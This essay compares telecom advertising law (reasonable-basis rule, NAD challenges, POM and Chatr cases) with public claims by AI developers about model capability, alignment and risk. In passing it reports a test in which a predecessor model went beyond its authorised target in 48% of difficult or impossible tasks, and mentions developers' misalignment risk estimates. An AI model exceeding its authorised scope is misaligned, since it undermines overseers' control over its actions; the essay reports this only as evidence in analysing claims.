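# Substantiation Standards for Public Claims about AI Capability and Safety: Lessons from Telecom Regulation

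## Telecom and AI performance claims and the bodies that check them

Advertising rules in many countries require a company to have evidence for a factual claim, such as that its product is faster or more accurate, before making the claim to the public. This evidence is called substantiation. Phone and internet carriers have fought over this rule for decades because they advertise speed and coverage against each other and complain about their rivals' claims. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar public claims about what their models can do and how safe they are.

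The mobile carrier T-Mobile describes its service as "America's largest, fastest and most awarded 5G network". OpenAI called its new model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. "Aligned" here means roughly that the model does what its makers and users intend. Other AI claims are more modest in tone. In a September 2026 report on its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low rather than very low". That is still a factual claim, and arguably harder to check than the slogans.

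The seller knows far more than the buyer in all of these cases. A carrier can see the traffic on every mast it runs, while a customer has only one phone. AI developers also keep some models internal, so customers cannot test them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release and that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

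A buyer also can't rerun most of the evidence behind "most aligned". The alignment table in OpenAI's launch post has six rows, and four of them are labelled "internal". Only one row gives figures for any other company's models. That row reports OpenAI's own test of safety while operating a computer, on which Astra scored 2.4% and three Anthropic models scored 9.5% to 18.3% (lower is better). The gap is large, but it comes from one test against one competitor, and the slogan compares Astra with every model in the world. The evidence for "most intelligent" is mixed. On a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which OpenAI printed in the same post, Astra scores 61.2, below Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Astra leads on many other tests in the post, so whether "most intelligent" is false depends on what "intelligent" means.

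The product also varies with place, time and use. Verizon, another big American carrier, once advertised the "Fastest 5G in the World". The service existed in parts of 55 cities by October 2020, and Verizon's 5G customers connected to it 0.5% of the time, according to BBB National Programs' *Telecommunications Advertising Digest* (2025). Speeds also vary over time because networks get congested and carriers may slow down customers who have used up a monthly allowance.

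AI models' performance varies mainly with how they are used. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that passes the game to the model and keeps its notes) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the standard harness and reasoning effort set to "low", Astra scored 17.5%. OpenAI's launch post gives the 99.9% score, with a footnote about the harness. For ordinary users, even the model that answers can change. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company's safeguards hand many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, so a customer who pays for Fable may be reading another model's answer.

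### Four terms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against Workado is a simple example of **substantiation** applied to AI. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed to have developed it on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The final order allows Workado to advertise how well such tools work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim, and requires it to keep that evidence. American law uses a standard called the reasonable basis to determine how much evidence is enough.

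**Burden of proof** is the duty to prove a point, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is insufficient. In 2017 Verizon disputed T-Mobile's claim to have the fastest 4G network before the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body. T-Mobile relied on speed tests that ordinary people had run on their phones. Verizon had just introduced unlimited plans, and argued that its customers were testing more often than usual because the network had begun to slow some of them down. NAD concluded that the data *might* have favoured T-Mobile, so it recommended that T-Mobile drop the claim (National Advertising Division, *NAD Declines to Rely on Crowd-Sourced Data to Support T-Mobile's 'Fastest Claim'*, 2017). Verizon did not have to show that its own network was faster. If it had sued instead, it would have had to prove T-Mobile's claim false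 or misleading.

**Test method** is how a measurement is made. A crowdsourced test pools measurements from ordinary users, who choose when and where to test. A drive test sends testers along set routes with known devices. For the first half of 2026, Ookla, which crowdsources measurements through an app, named T-Mobile the best mobile network in the US. RootMetrics, which uses drive tests, had AT&T and Verizon tied for overall performance, with T-Mobile and AT&T sharing the speed award. The two reports came out about a week apart, and RootMetrics is part of Ookla, according to Fierce Network's *Ookla, Opensignal give T-Mobile more network ammo*. One company therefore published different winners for the same half-year, and both results could be right because the two methods measure different things.

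A **challenge process** is a procedure by which outsiders dispute a claim and the claimant must answer. Verizon's 2017 complaint against T-Mobile, which succeeded only in part, is again a good example. Verizon also objected to T-Mobile's coverage claims, and T-Mobile answered with a calculation that its network covered 99.7% as many Americans as Verizon's. The National Advertising Division (NAD) accepted the figure. But because people live close together, a network can reach most of them without covering most of the land. T-Mobile conceded that it did not match Verizon by land area, so NAD told it to remove imagery that suggested a geographic comparison.

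### Who checks telecom claims

In the United States the work falls to four kinds of body:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive claims across most of the economy, and can sue a company or bind it with an order like the one against Workado.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the carriers themselves: it licenses the airwaves, collects coverage data, issues fines and hears complaints, such as the one in Law360's *Verizon Asks FCC To Dismiss Data Speed Complaint* from a customer whose plan slowed down after 200 gigabytes.
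- NAD hears disputes that competitors, consumers or public interest groups bring, and recommends changes, which advertisers follow voluntarily.
- The courts can halt an advertisement and award damages when a competitor sues under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on false advertising.

Other countries divide the job differently:

- In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority rules on individual advertisements and tells companies to withdraw or change misleading ones.
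- Also in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies that break consumer law.
- Canada's Competition Bureau investigates misleading advertising and can ask a tribunal or court to impose penalties.
- The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can take carriers to the Federal Court for penalties, and has also run its own programme of broadband speed tests.

NAD decides many of the American disputes but cannot compel anyone to comply. BBB National Programs, which runs NAD, reports a high rate of compliance, and NAD refers advertisers who refuse to agencies such as the FTC. T-Mobile has resisted NAD more than once. It agreed to follow the 2017 recommendation, then announced that it would keep calling its network the fastest because it had found newer data (Fortune, 2017). In 2025, AT&T challenged T-Mobile's claim to have more 5G capacity than its competitors, and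 T-Mobile declined to take part, citing a lawsuit that AT&T had brought against BBB National Programs. NAD's only recourse was to refer the matter to the FTC, as BBB National Programs announced in *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

A judge has more power and can order a company to stop an advertisement. Verizon sued T-Mobile in early 2026 over advertisements that promised customers savings of more than $1,000 a year if they switched, and asked for triple damages, according to Claims Journal (2026). On March 30, a federal court in New York granted a preliminary injunction (a halt to the campaign while the case continues). T-Mobile had compared its own promotional price with Verizon's full price and added the cost of extras that most Verizon customers don't buy. The court corrected for this and found a saving of $228.84 a year, according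 to the legal commentary *Court enjoins T-Mobile's "Save over $1000" campaign for comparing apples to oranges* (2026). The claim was about price, which is easier to recalculate than network speed, but courts can stop advertisements about either.

Carriers repeatedly challenge each other's advertising. Neenan (2026) reported in *T-Mobile Countersuing AT&T for False Ads* that by September 2026 T-Mobile was suing AT&T for the same advertising practices AT&T had accused it of a month earlier. The public gets some benefit from these disputes because each company pays lawyers to find the weak points in the others' claims, though it would be naive to see the disputes as a public service.

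### Where AI developers make their claims

AI developers spread their claims over several kinds of document, with different readers.

The launch post is the closest thing to an advertisement. It announces a model to customers, journalists and programmers, and mixes achievements with promotional language. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These claims are specific enough for an expert to check. Safety claims can appear in a separate post. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI called the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its previous model.

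Most launch posts include a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as ARC-AGI-3, that developers and testers use to compare models. The tables matter most to engineers and companies choosing which model to buy, and to competitors and investors. They need careful reading, even though they look like neutral measurement. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 has fourteen rows, but the headline scores in the two cybersecurity rows and the protein design row belong to Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, which customers must apply to use. According to a note under the table, each developer's scores on one of the cybersecurity benchmarks come from "unique tasks". The tasks in that row are therefore not fixed across companies, so it is hard to see what comparing the scores would mean.

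A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, limits and risks. It can run past 200 pages, and its readers are mostly safety researchers, specialist journalists and the staff who assess risk for large customers. Its language tends to be more careful than the launch post's. OpenAI's launch post for Astra reports near the top that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor. Six days after first publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's account of limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This warning concerns the same body of testing as the 0% figure, which many more people will have seen.

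Risk reports estimate how likely a company's models are to cause a catastrophe, and they are written for governments, outside evaluators and the company's own staff as much as for customers. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Axios reported that by August the company had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A telecom carrier would be unlikely to volunteer similar information about its network, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so, but outsiders still have little way to check whether "low" is accurate.

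Anthropic wrote the April report to carry out its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a safety policy like this one, a company publicly commits to test for certain dangers and take certain precautions. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, under which it rated Astra's cybersecurity abilities "Critical". Legislators, regulators and employees read these policies. The policies consist mostly of promises, but a company makes a factual claim whenever it announces that a model has crossed a threshold or that the company has followed its own rules.

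Securities filings are the documents that companies must give regulators and investors when they sell shares to the public. They are written for investors, and securities law sets its own penalties for false statements in them.

The FTC or NAD could easily treat a launch post as advertising. It is less clear how they would treat a risk report, which doesn't directly sell anything but may reassure the people who decide whether a model gets used.

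### Which telecom rules could carry over

The duty to have evidence before making a claim seems easy to apply to AI, since it doesn't depend on telecom infrastructure and the FTC has already imposed it on Workado. Other telecom rules depend on features that AI lacks. Verizon and T-Mobile could argue about whose phones to count while agreeing on what they were measuring, because download speed has a standard unit, megabits per second, whereas there is no unit for how "aligned" a model is. A carrier that doubts a competitor's claim can also buy the competitor's phones and test them while driving around. An AI developer can similarly buy access to a competitor's released model, but not to an unreleased one such as Model 2.

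Performance claims can also go out of date quickly. In 2017 the National Advertising Division cautioned carriers to re-examine their claims regularly because networks constantly change. Anthropic published its report on Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and replaced the model with Fable 5.2 on November 9.

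## What a claim asserts

In 2018 T-Mobile was advertising "the best unlimited network", and it had good evidence that its network was fast. Two measurement firms, Ookla and OpenSignal, had gathered speed data from ordinary users, and T-Mobile had become the first American carrier to win every category of OpenSignal's awards. AT&T challenged the slogan, and NAD recommended that T-Mobile drop it, according to Truth in Advertising's *T-Mobile's 'Best Unlimited Network' Claims* (2018). The word "best" implied more than speed, since people also use a network for calls and texts and care about its coverage and reliability. T-Mobile had no evidence that it led in any of these, or that consumers rank speed above coverage or reliability. It said it would appeal.

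The same data would have come much closer to supporting a slogan about download speed. Nobody can judge whether evidence is adequate without first knowing what the claim means. *Dietary Supplements*, an FTC staff guide, tells advertisers to identify every claim an ad conveys before assessing the science. An advertiser that started with its data could choose whichever meaning the data fit.

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) judges an ad by the overall impression it makes on a consumer acting reasonably, not by the meaning the advertiser chooses. If reasonable people could take an ad in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But the FTC does not hold sellers responsible for a misunderstanding held by only a few people, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also considers the audience, so it would judge a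 drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

### Express and implied claims

An express claim is what a statement says explicitly. An implied claim is what a reasonable audience takes from it beyond the words. T-Mobile's 2017 coverage advertising contained both. The words compared the number of people covered ("99% of the Americans that Verizon covers"), while the pictures implied a comparison of territory. The National Advertising Division accepted the number but told T-Mobile to remove the pictures. That seems the right remedy, because the pictures had added a false implied claim to a true express one.

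AT&T's "5G E" label is an even purer case, because it contained hardly any express claim. At the start of 2019 AT&T began changing the network symbol on some customers' phones from "LTE", the usual name for 4G, to "5G E", short for "5G Evolution". The phones had not changed and could not connect to a 5G network. AT&T had upgraded its 4G network with techniques its competitors also used. Sprint, then a rival carrier, sued in February 2019 and cited its own survey, in which 54% of consumers thought that "5G E" was as good as 5G or better. The two companies settled within months and AT&T kept the label. T-Mobile then complained to NAD, and in May 2020 NAD's appeal body recommended that AT&T stop advertising "5G Evolution". AT&T complied in its advertisements but left the symbol on the phones.

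No speed test could have settled that dispute, because everyone agreed that the network was not 5G. The only open question was what customers understood by the label. A competitor-funded survey deserves some suspicion, but even a simple survey can show that people read "5G E" as a kind of 5G.

The FTC can sometimes determine what an ad implies without surveying consumers. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1992, Kraft had advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk. This was roughly true, but processing removed some of the calcium, and the ads talked about calcium. The court let the FTC conclude from the ads alone that Kraft was implying a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. When an implied claim is less obvious, FTC policy calls for outside evidence of how consumers read the ad.

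### Puffery

Puffery is praise too vague to test, and the law doesn't require evidence for it. The FTC generally leaves exaggeration alone if ordinary consumers would not take it seriously. But it refused to excuse a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

Whether a claim is puffery therefore depends heavily on its context. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan was puffery on its own. The court thought it took on a more factual meaning once Papa John's ran it alongside ads comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it could not show that the comparison affected anyone's choice of pizza. Similarly, according to Kelley Drye's *Best Guesses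 for "Best" Claims* (2023), NAD has often asked whether an advertiser ties the word "best" to measurable attributes. *Best Explanation and Update on Puffery You Will Ever Read* (Colaizzi, Crook and colleagues, 2017) describes a trend of courts demanding evidence for what would normally be puffery when it forms part of a comparison with competitors.

Companies use the same defence against investors. Courts dismiss some corporate statements as too vague or optimistic to matter, on the assumption that investors ignore them. That assumption is open to doubt, given how much companies spend on writing such statements. Osovsky (2016), in *Puffery on the Market*, examined 233 federal decisions and set out to test it.

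### Promises and "tests prove" claims

Someone who makes a promise about future conduct tells the audience that they intend to keep it, though the promise itself is neither true nor false when made. A promise can also mislead people about what the speaker is promising. In 2024 AT&T challenged T-Mobile's "Price Lock" on home internet. T-Mobile could still raise the price, and had promised only to pay the final month's bill of customers who left because of an increase. NAD recommended that T-Mobile drop or change the phrase. The FTC's 1983 statement also lists failure to perform promised services among the practices the agency has found deceptive.

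An advertiser who writes "tests prove" claims both that the product does something and that a particular kind of evidence shows it. The FTC (1984) expects an advertiser who writes "tests prove" or "studies show" to have at least the evidence it advertises. An advertiser can therefore break the rule even if the product works, because the tests never took place. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) lists showing people in lab coats as another way to make this kind of claim.

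In the FTC's view, even a plain factual claim implies that the company making it has some basis for it. Someone who reads that a phone battery lasts 20 hours will assume that the maker has some reason to think so. Adding "tests prove" tells the reader what that reason is.

Benchmark tables are almost by definition "tests prove" claims. When OpenAI reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, it was claiming to have run the test and got that result. Because the figure appeared near the top of a launch post, many readers will also have taken it as a guide to how Astra behaves in ordinary use. Supporting that implied claim would require much broader evidence than the test provides.

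### Five phrases in AI marketing

AI developers' favourite phrases differ a lot in how much they commit the speaker to.

Researchers use "state of the art" fairly precisely to mean the best known result on a particular task at a particular date. A developer that names the benchmark has made a testable claim. To support it, the developer would have to compare its model with every current rival on the same tasks, with similar software and amounts of computing, and date the result. Without a named task, as in "our state-of-the-art assistant", the phrase is mostly puffery and means little more than "modern". It is unclear whether the comparison includes models that other companies have not released, but customers would probably assume it doesn't, because they can't buy those models.

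When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the model to a PhD-level expert. "PhD-level" could mean that a model answers exam questions as well as people with doctorates do, or that it can do the work they are paid for, which is what an employer would care about. To support the first meaning, a developer needs scores for the model and for PhD holders on the same questions. To support the second, it needs a sample of actual research tasks, experts who attempt them with the same time and tools, and judges who don't know whose work they are reading. It would also have to do this for every field, or name the fields it tested.

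"PhD-level" seems closer to a claim that needs evidence than to puffery, though some would call it puffery. It names a qualification that people recognise, as "robot lawyer" does and "Like an expert in your pocket" does not, and the case for requiring evidence is stronger if a score appears beside it. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, calls the "expert in your pocket" slogan puffery in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), but accepts that a company needs evidence to say that its AI replaces a lawyer. The FTC had already acted against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" and, the agency alleged, had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's.

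"Safest" has the same problem as "best unlimited network". To support the claim, a developer would need to run the same tests on its own model and its main competitors' current models, covering each kind of harm that readers would have in mind. If its model refused more requests for help with weapons but was easier to trick into revealing private data, the developer would need some reason to think that users care more about weapons than about privacy before calling it the safest. A developer could avoid this problem by naming the harm ("refused the most weapons requests in our test"). It would struggle to argue that "safest" on its own is puffery, because the FTC presumes that safety claims matter to consumers.

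"Low risk" is an estimate, which advertising law treats roughly like an opinion. Under the 1983 statement, an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, misdescribes its basis, or leads people to take it as fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court similarly held that an honest opinion can mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about how it was formed. To make "low" testable, a developer would have to specify the event, the period, the safeguards, and the range of probabilities that counts as "low". Without those definitions, an outsider can check little beyond whether the developer carried out the assessment it describes and believed the result. Even with them, the evidence must be indirect, because nobody can measure the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened.

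"We follow our safety policy" is a factual claim about conduct, and probably the easiest of the five to check. An auditor could list every commitment in the policy, then look for dated records that the company ran each test before release and that the right person approved the result. A single late form might not make the statement misleading, but a skipped test would. "We will follow our safety policy" is a promise, and its value depends on how easily the company can rewrite the policy. A developer that weakens its policy and follows the weaker version has kept its promise literally, but readers who remember the old version may feel misled, as T-Mobile's customers did about the Price Lock.

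### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026, docket FTC-2026-0859) would read AI marketing much more ambitiously, finding the same implied claim across the whole industry.

The FTC begins its argument with company slogans, quoting xAI, which calls its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic, which describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". It concludes that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". The FTC says consumers rely on this and, more than 90% of the time, accept answers without checking them. A company that quietly steers its model towards some other goal may therefore deceive them. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy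 Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* reproduces the central passage, in which the FTC writes that consumers have "no basis to believe" that AI systems aim at outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives".

The FTC's proposal covers deliberate design choices, not ordinary factual errors that result from the limits of the technology. Developers could avoid liability by disclosing their other goals prominently. Neither a good motive nor a state law requiring the steering would excuse them. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI law and argued that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. The previous December, President Trump had ordered the agency to address the subject.

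The statement does not appear to be final. The Federal Register lists it as a proposal with no effective date, and comments closed on July 31, 2026. A final version would explain how the FTC interprets the existing ban on deception, but it would not be binding law, and the agency would still have to prove its case against each company.

Critics came from several political directions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, filed jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. Their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that a language model has no neutral, accurate state from which a developer could depart, because developers make value judgements at every stage of training. Its central objection is that, under the Constitution, the government can stop a company from describing its product falsely but cannot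 decide which answers are accurate enough, any more than it could make a newspaper print a warning about its editorial slant. The groups also point out that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, so deriving a single claim from them is odd.

The *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws but opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing". The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the factual premise that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate. That objection has force in a case like hiring, where fixing a model that underrates good applicants from one group improves its accuracy. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National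 Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to evaluate the news itself.

Sayyed's objections are the most useful here because he accepts much of the theory, including that undisclosed steering can deceive people and that a good motive doesn't excuse it. But he thinks that many of the quoted slogans are puffery, and that the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence for each company to show that consumers draw the specific conclusion it attributes to them. The figure on fact-checking shows that people rely on AI answers, but it doesn't measure what they think developers train models to do. Sayyed also finds the proposal one-sided because its examples of deceptive steering involve goals such as "equity", while it exempts refusals made for cybersecurity, which can frustrate a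 user just as much.

The critics are right about the evidence. In the Kraft case, the FTC interpreted one company's calcium ads, and Sprint at least offered a survey. Here the agency has combined different companies' slogans into a claim that none of them made, without asking consumers what they understood. Since it requires advertisers to have evidence before they make a claim, it should have evidence for its own. The underlying idea is still sound in a narrower form. Sayyed would limit it to things that can be checked, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or obeyed a limit its maker announced. If a developer promised shopping advice free of commercial influence but secretly trained its model to favour a partner's products, ordinary deception law would be enough.

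### Whether a system card is advertising

This analysis assumes that advertising law applies to the document. It almost certainly applies to a launch post. System cards and research papers are harder cases, because the First Amendment gives the government far less room to punish false statements in scientific or political debate than in commercial speech. The Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech.

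A system card can plausibly be called commercial speech. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a condom maker's pamphlets, including one about venereal disease. The pamphlets discussed public health, but they were advertisements, they referred to products and the company had an economic motive. The Court held that these three facts together made the pamphlets commercial speech, though none was enough alone. The FTC took a similar approach to R.J. Reynolds, which had paid for newspaper space to discuss a study of heart disease and smoking. The text read like an editorial and named no brand, but in 1988 the FTC refused to treat it as outside its jurisdiction. The agency's later guidance (FTC, 2016) still cites that case on how to identify commercial speech. California's Supreme Court went further in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), holding that Nike's public statements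 about conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on the question.

A system card fits parts of this pattern. It names a product and makes factual claims about the seller's own testing. The seller publishes it, usually on launch day, and large customers read it before they buy.

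The opposing argument rests mainly on *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics*, a 2013 federal appeals decision. A drug company had sponsored a journal article that concluded its treatment for premature babies had lower death rates than a competitor's, and the competitor sued for false advertising. The court held that false advertising law doesn't cover conclusions drawn from honest data on a question scientists still dispute, and that the company could circulate the article's conclusions as long as it didn't distort them. Much of a system card consists of similar conclusions. Scientists still dispute whether a test for deception measures deception, for example, and a judge is poorly placed to decide. System cards also report bad results, which is unusual in an advertisement, and a developer that feared a lawsuit over every sentence might publish less. But the article in *ONY* had been submitted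 to peer review and disclosed its methods, while a developer publishes its own card and may withhold the test questions.

A 1994 case about physics journals probably offers the most sensible way to separate research from advertising. The American Institute of Physics had published surveys that rated its own journals the best value for money, and a rival publisher, Gordon and Breach, sued. A federal court in New York held that the articles themselves were protected, but that sending them to librarians, who buy journals, was commercial promotion. On that approach, a researcher could argue in a system card that a new test measures honesty without risking a false advertising suit. The company would need proper substantiation once its sales staff sent the same page to a bank, or its launch post quoted the score. The FTC drew a similar line with POM Wonderful, which had sponsored real medical research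 on its pomegranate juice. The agency went after the advertisements that used the research to promise health benefits, and an appeals court largely upheld its decision in 2015.

A cautious system card may not correct the impression left by a bolder launch post. The FTC's 1983 statement warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If that holds for text on the same page, it should hold more strongly for a caveat in a separate 200-page document.

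## Who must prove a claim, and when

In 2010 the Canadian carrier Rogers advertised that customers of Chatr, its new discount brand, would have "fewer dropped calls" than customers of several younger companies. A court later found that Rogers had broken the law in four cities because it had advertised the claim there before testing it. Nobody had proved the claim false, and tests Rogers ran after the launch supported it.

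The outcome of a dispute over a public claim depends on three separate questions: who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is unclear; how strong the proof must be; and whether the company must have the evidence before it makes the claim or can rely on a test conducted for the trial. Laws combine the answers in different ways. The burden can even shift during a single dispute, as it does in some challenges to American coverage maps.

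Asking when a claim must be proved only makes sense if an unsubstantiated claim differs from a false one. A claim is unsubstantiated if its maker lacked adequate evidence when making it, even if it turns out to be true. Suppose a developer claims, based on a guess, that its model invents fewer facts than a competitor's, and a later test confirms this. The claim was true all along but unsubstantiated when the developer made it. Readers can't tell a guess from a finding when both are worded the same way, which is a reason to penalise even a correct guess, though doing so can look harsh.

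### The reasonable-basis rule

Since the early 1970s, American advertisers have had to hold evidence for a claim before they make it. Before that, the FTC generally had to prove that an advertisement was deceptive, and by then the campaign had usually ended. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, gives an extreme example. The FTC spent fifteen years pursuing the makers of Geritol, who advertised it as a cure for fatigue, before it won fines of a little over $800,000.

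The new rule came from a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment that Pfizer had advertised as able to anaesthetise nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC decided that Pfizer needed support for such statements before making them, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. A company that advertised without a "reasonable basis" broke the law even if its product worked as described.

The FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering six factors, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors: the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

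Two photo identification apps might both be advertised as 95% accurate, one for labeling garden flowers and the other for telling foragers which mushrooms are safe to eat. The products are similar and each test photo costs about the same, but a mistake by the mushroom app can kill someone, so its maker needs much better evidence. The maker would need to test the app on photos, taken in poor light, of the mushrooms people most often confuse, and report the dangerous errors separately.

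High testing costs, by contrast, can reduce the evidence a company needs. If a company claims that its AI tutor improves children's exam results years later, the FTC might accept a shorter study instead of a full trial lasting years, as long as the company didn't overstate what the study showed. When testing is cheap, an advertiser has little excuse for skipping it. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) reports that independent testing put it at 53% on general content. An afternoon of testing on a few hundred texts of known origin could have revealed the problem.

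The FTC's factors are less helpful for a claim such as "our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon". An error could be catastrophic, which is a reason to require very strong evidence, but the tests are expensive and experts disagree about how to interpret them. The FTC has never published weights for the factors. High testing costs would be a poor reason to accept weaker evidence here, since the developer could make a narrower claim.

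The FTC reaffirmed the rule in its 1984 policy statement and explained how it uses evidence gathered after a claim is made. It may use such evidence to decide whether a case is worth bringing, to judge whether a gap in the earlier evidence mattered, or to write a narrower order. A company that can now show its claim was true may therefore avoid a lawsuit. But late evidence doesn't cancel the violation, and the FTC won't wait while a company looks for it.

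American advertisers carry only part of the burden of proof. If a company contests the case, the FTC has to show that the company's evidence was inadequate, usually with expert witnesses. The company can't win by pointing out that nobody knows whether the claim is true. It also doesn't have to publish its evidence. By 1984 the FTC had concluded that its public demands to whole industries were costly and achieved little, so it switched to confidential requests to individual companies. Confidential requests would suit an AI developer that wants to keep its test questions secret, but the public would have to rely on the FTC to ask for the evidence.

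### How much testing the FTC can demand

By 2010, the pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful and its owners had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies. Judge Srinivasan (2015), writing for a federal appeals court in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, explained that the problem was which of those studies the company advertised.

In one study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice for a year and nine did not. The drinkers' arterial walls became up to 30% thinner. Two larger randomised trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference from a placebo. POM knew this by 2006, but it delayed publication of the largest trial until 2009 and kept advertising the 30% figure. For erectile dysfunction, it advertised a one-question survey whose result just missed statistical significance, and left out the validated questionnaire from the same study, which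 showed no significant benefit.

The FTC found POM's disease claims deceptive because experts would want at least one randomised controlled trial to support them, and the court agreed. The court rejected POM's argument that such trials cost too much. POM had already paid for several, and a company that can't afford a trial can make a weaker claim if it openly discloses how limited its evidence is. Calling a study "promising" or "preliminary" didn't disclose enough, because the ads went on to describe the results in glowing terms.

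The court ruled against the FTC on one point, cutting the number of randomised trials POM must have before making any future disease claim from two to one. The FTC's own experts had wanted two trials for heart disease but thought one could be enough for the other two conditions. The judge also worried that the company could be barred from advertising a benefit even after one large, excellent trial had convinced every expert in the field. The order already required POM to weigh all the relevant evidence, so a second compulsory trial added little protection against cherry-picking.

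That last requirement would matter a lot for AI. A developer that runs twelve safety tests and advertises only the three in which its model came first is doing roughly what POM did, even if all three scores are correct. The court's objection to requiring a fixed number of trials also applies to AI. Requiring every developer to pass two named benchmarks would be simple to enforce, but it would reject other good evidence and accept a model that scored well on two bad tests.

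### Chatr's dropped calls

Canada puts the burden of proof on the advertiser more explicitly. Its Competition Act requires performance claims to rest on an "adequate and proper test". York University's *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Chatr Wireless Inc* (2014) quotes the wording that places the proof on "the person making the representation". Under a separate provision banning false or misleading claims, the Commissioner of Competition, who heads the Competition Bureau, must prove the case.

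Rogers launched Chatr in the summer of 2010 to compete with three new carriers, Wind Mobile, Public Mobile and Mobilicity. It promised "fewer dropped calls than new wireless carriers" and later "no worries about dropped calls", and several of the new carriers complained. That November the Commissioner brought proceedings under both provisions, seeking a $10 million penalty, refunds for customers and an end to the campaign (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Losing A Battle But Winning The War*, 2013).

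Rogers relied on drive tests, while the Commissioner relied on "switch" data, the call records that each carrier's own equipment produces. *Lessons To Be Learned From The Chatr Wireless Inc. And Rogers Communications* (Gowling WLG, 2013) reports that, by the Commissioner's count, Chatr dropped calls at a higher rate than certain new carriers on 84 of 92 days in Ottawa, and at a higher rate than one of them on 53 of 92 days in Toronto. The charge of false advertising still failed. After hearing extensive expert evidence, Justice Marrocco thought it dangerous to put much weight on a comparison of one carrier's records with another's. For Ottawa, in a passage that the technology site MobileSyrup quoted, the judge was "not satisfied" that the Commissioner had proved the claim false on a balance of probabilities.

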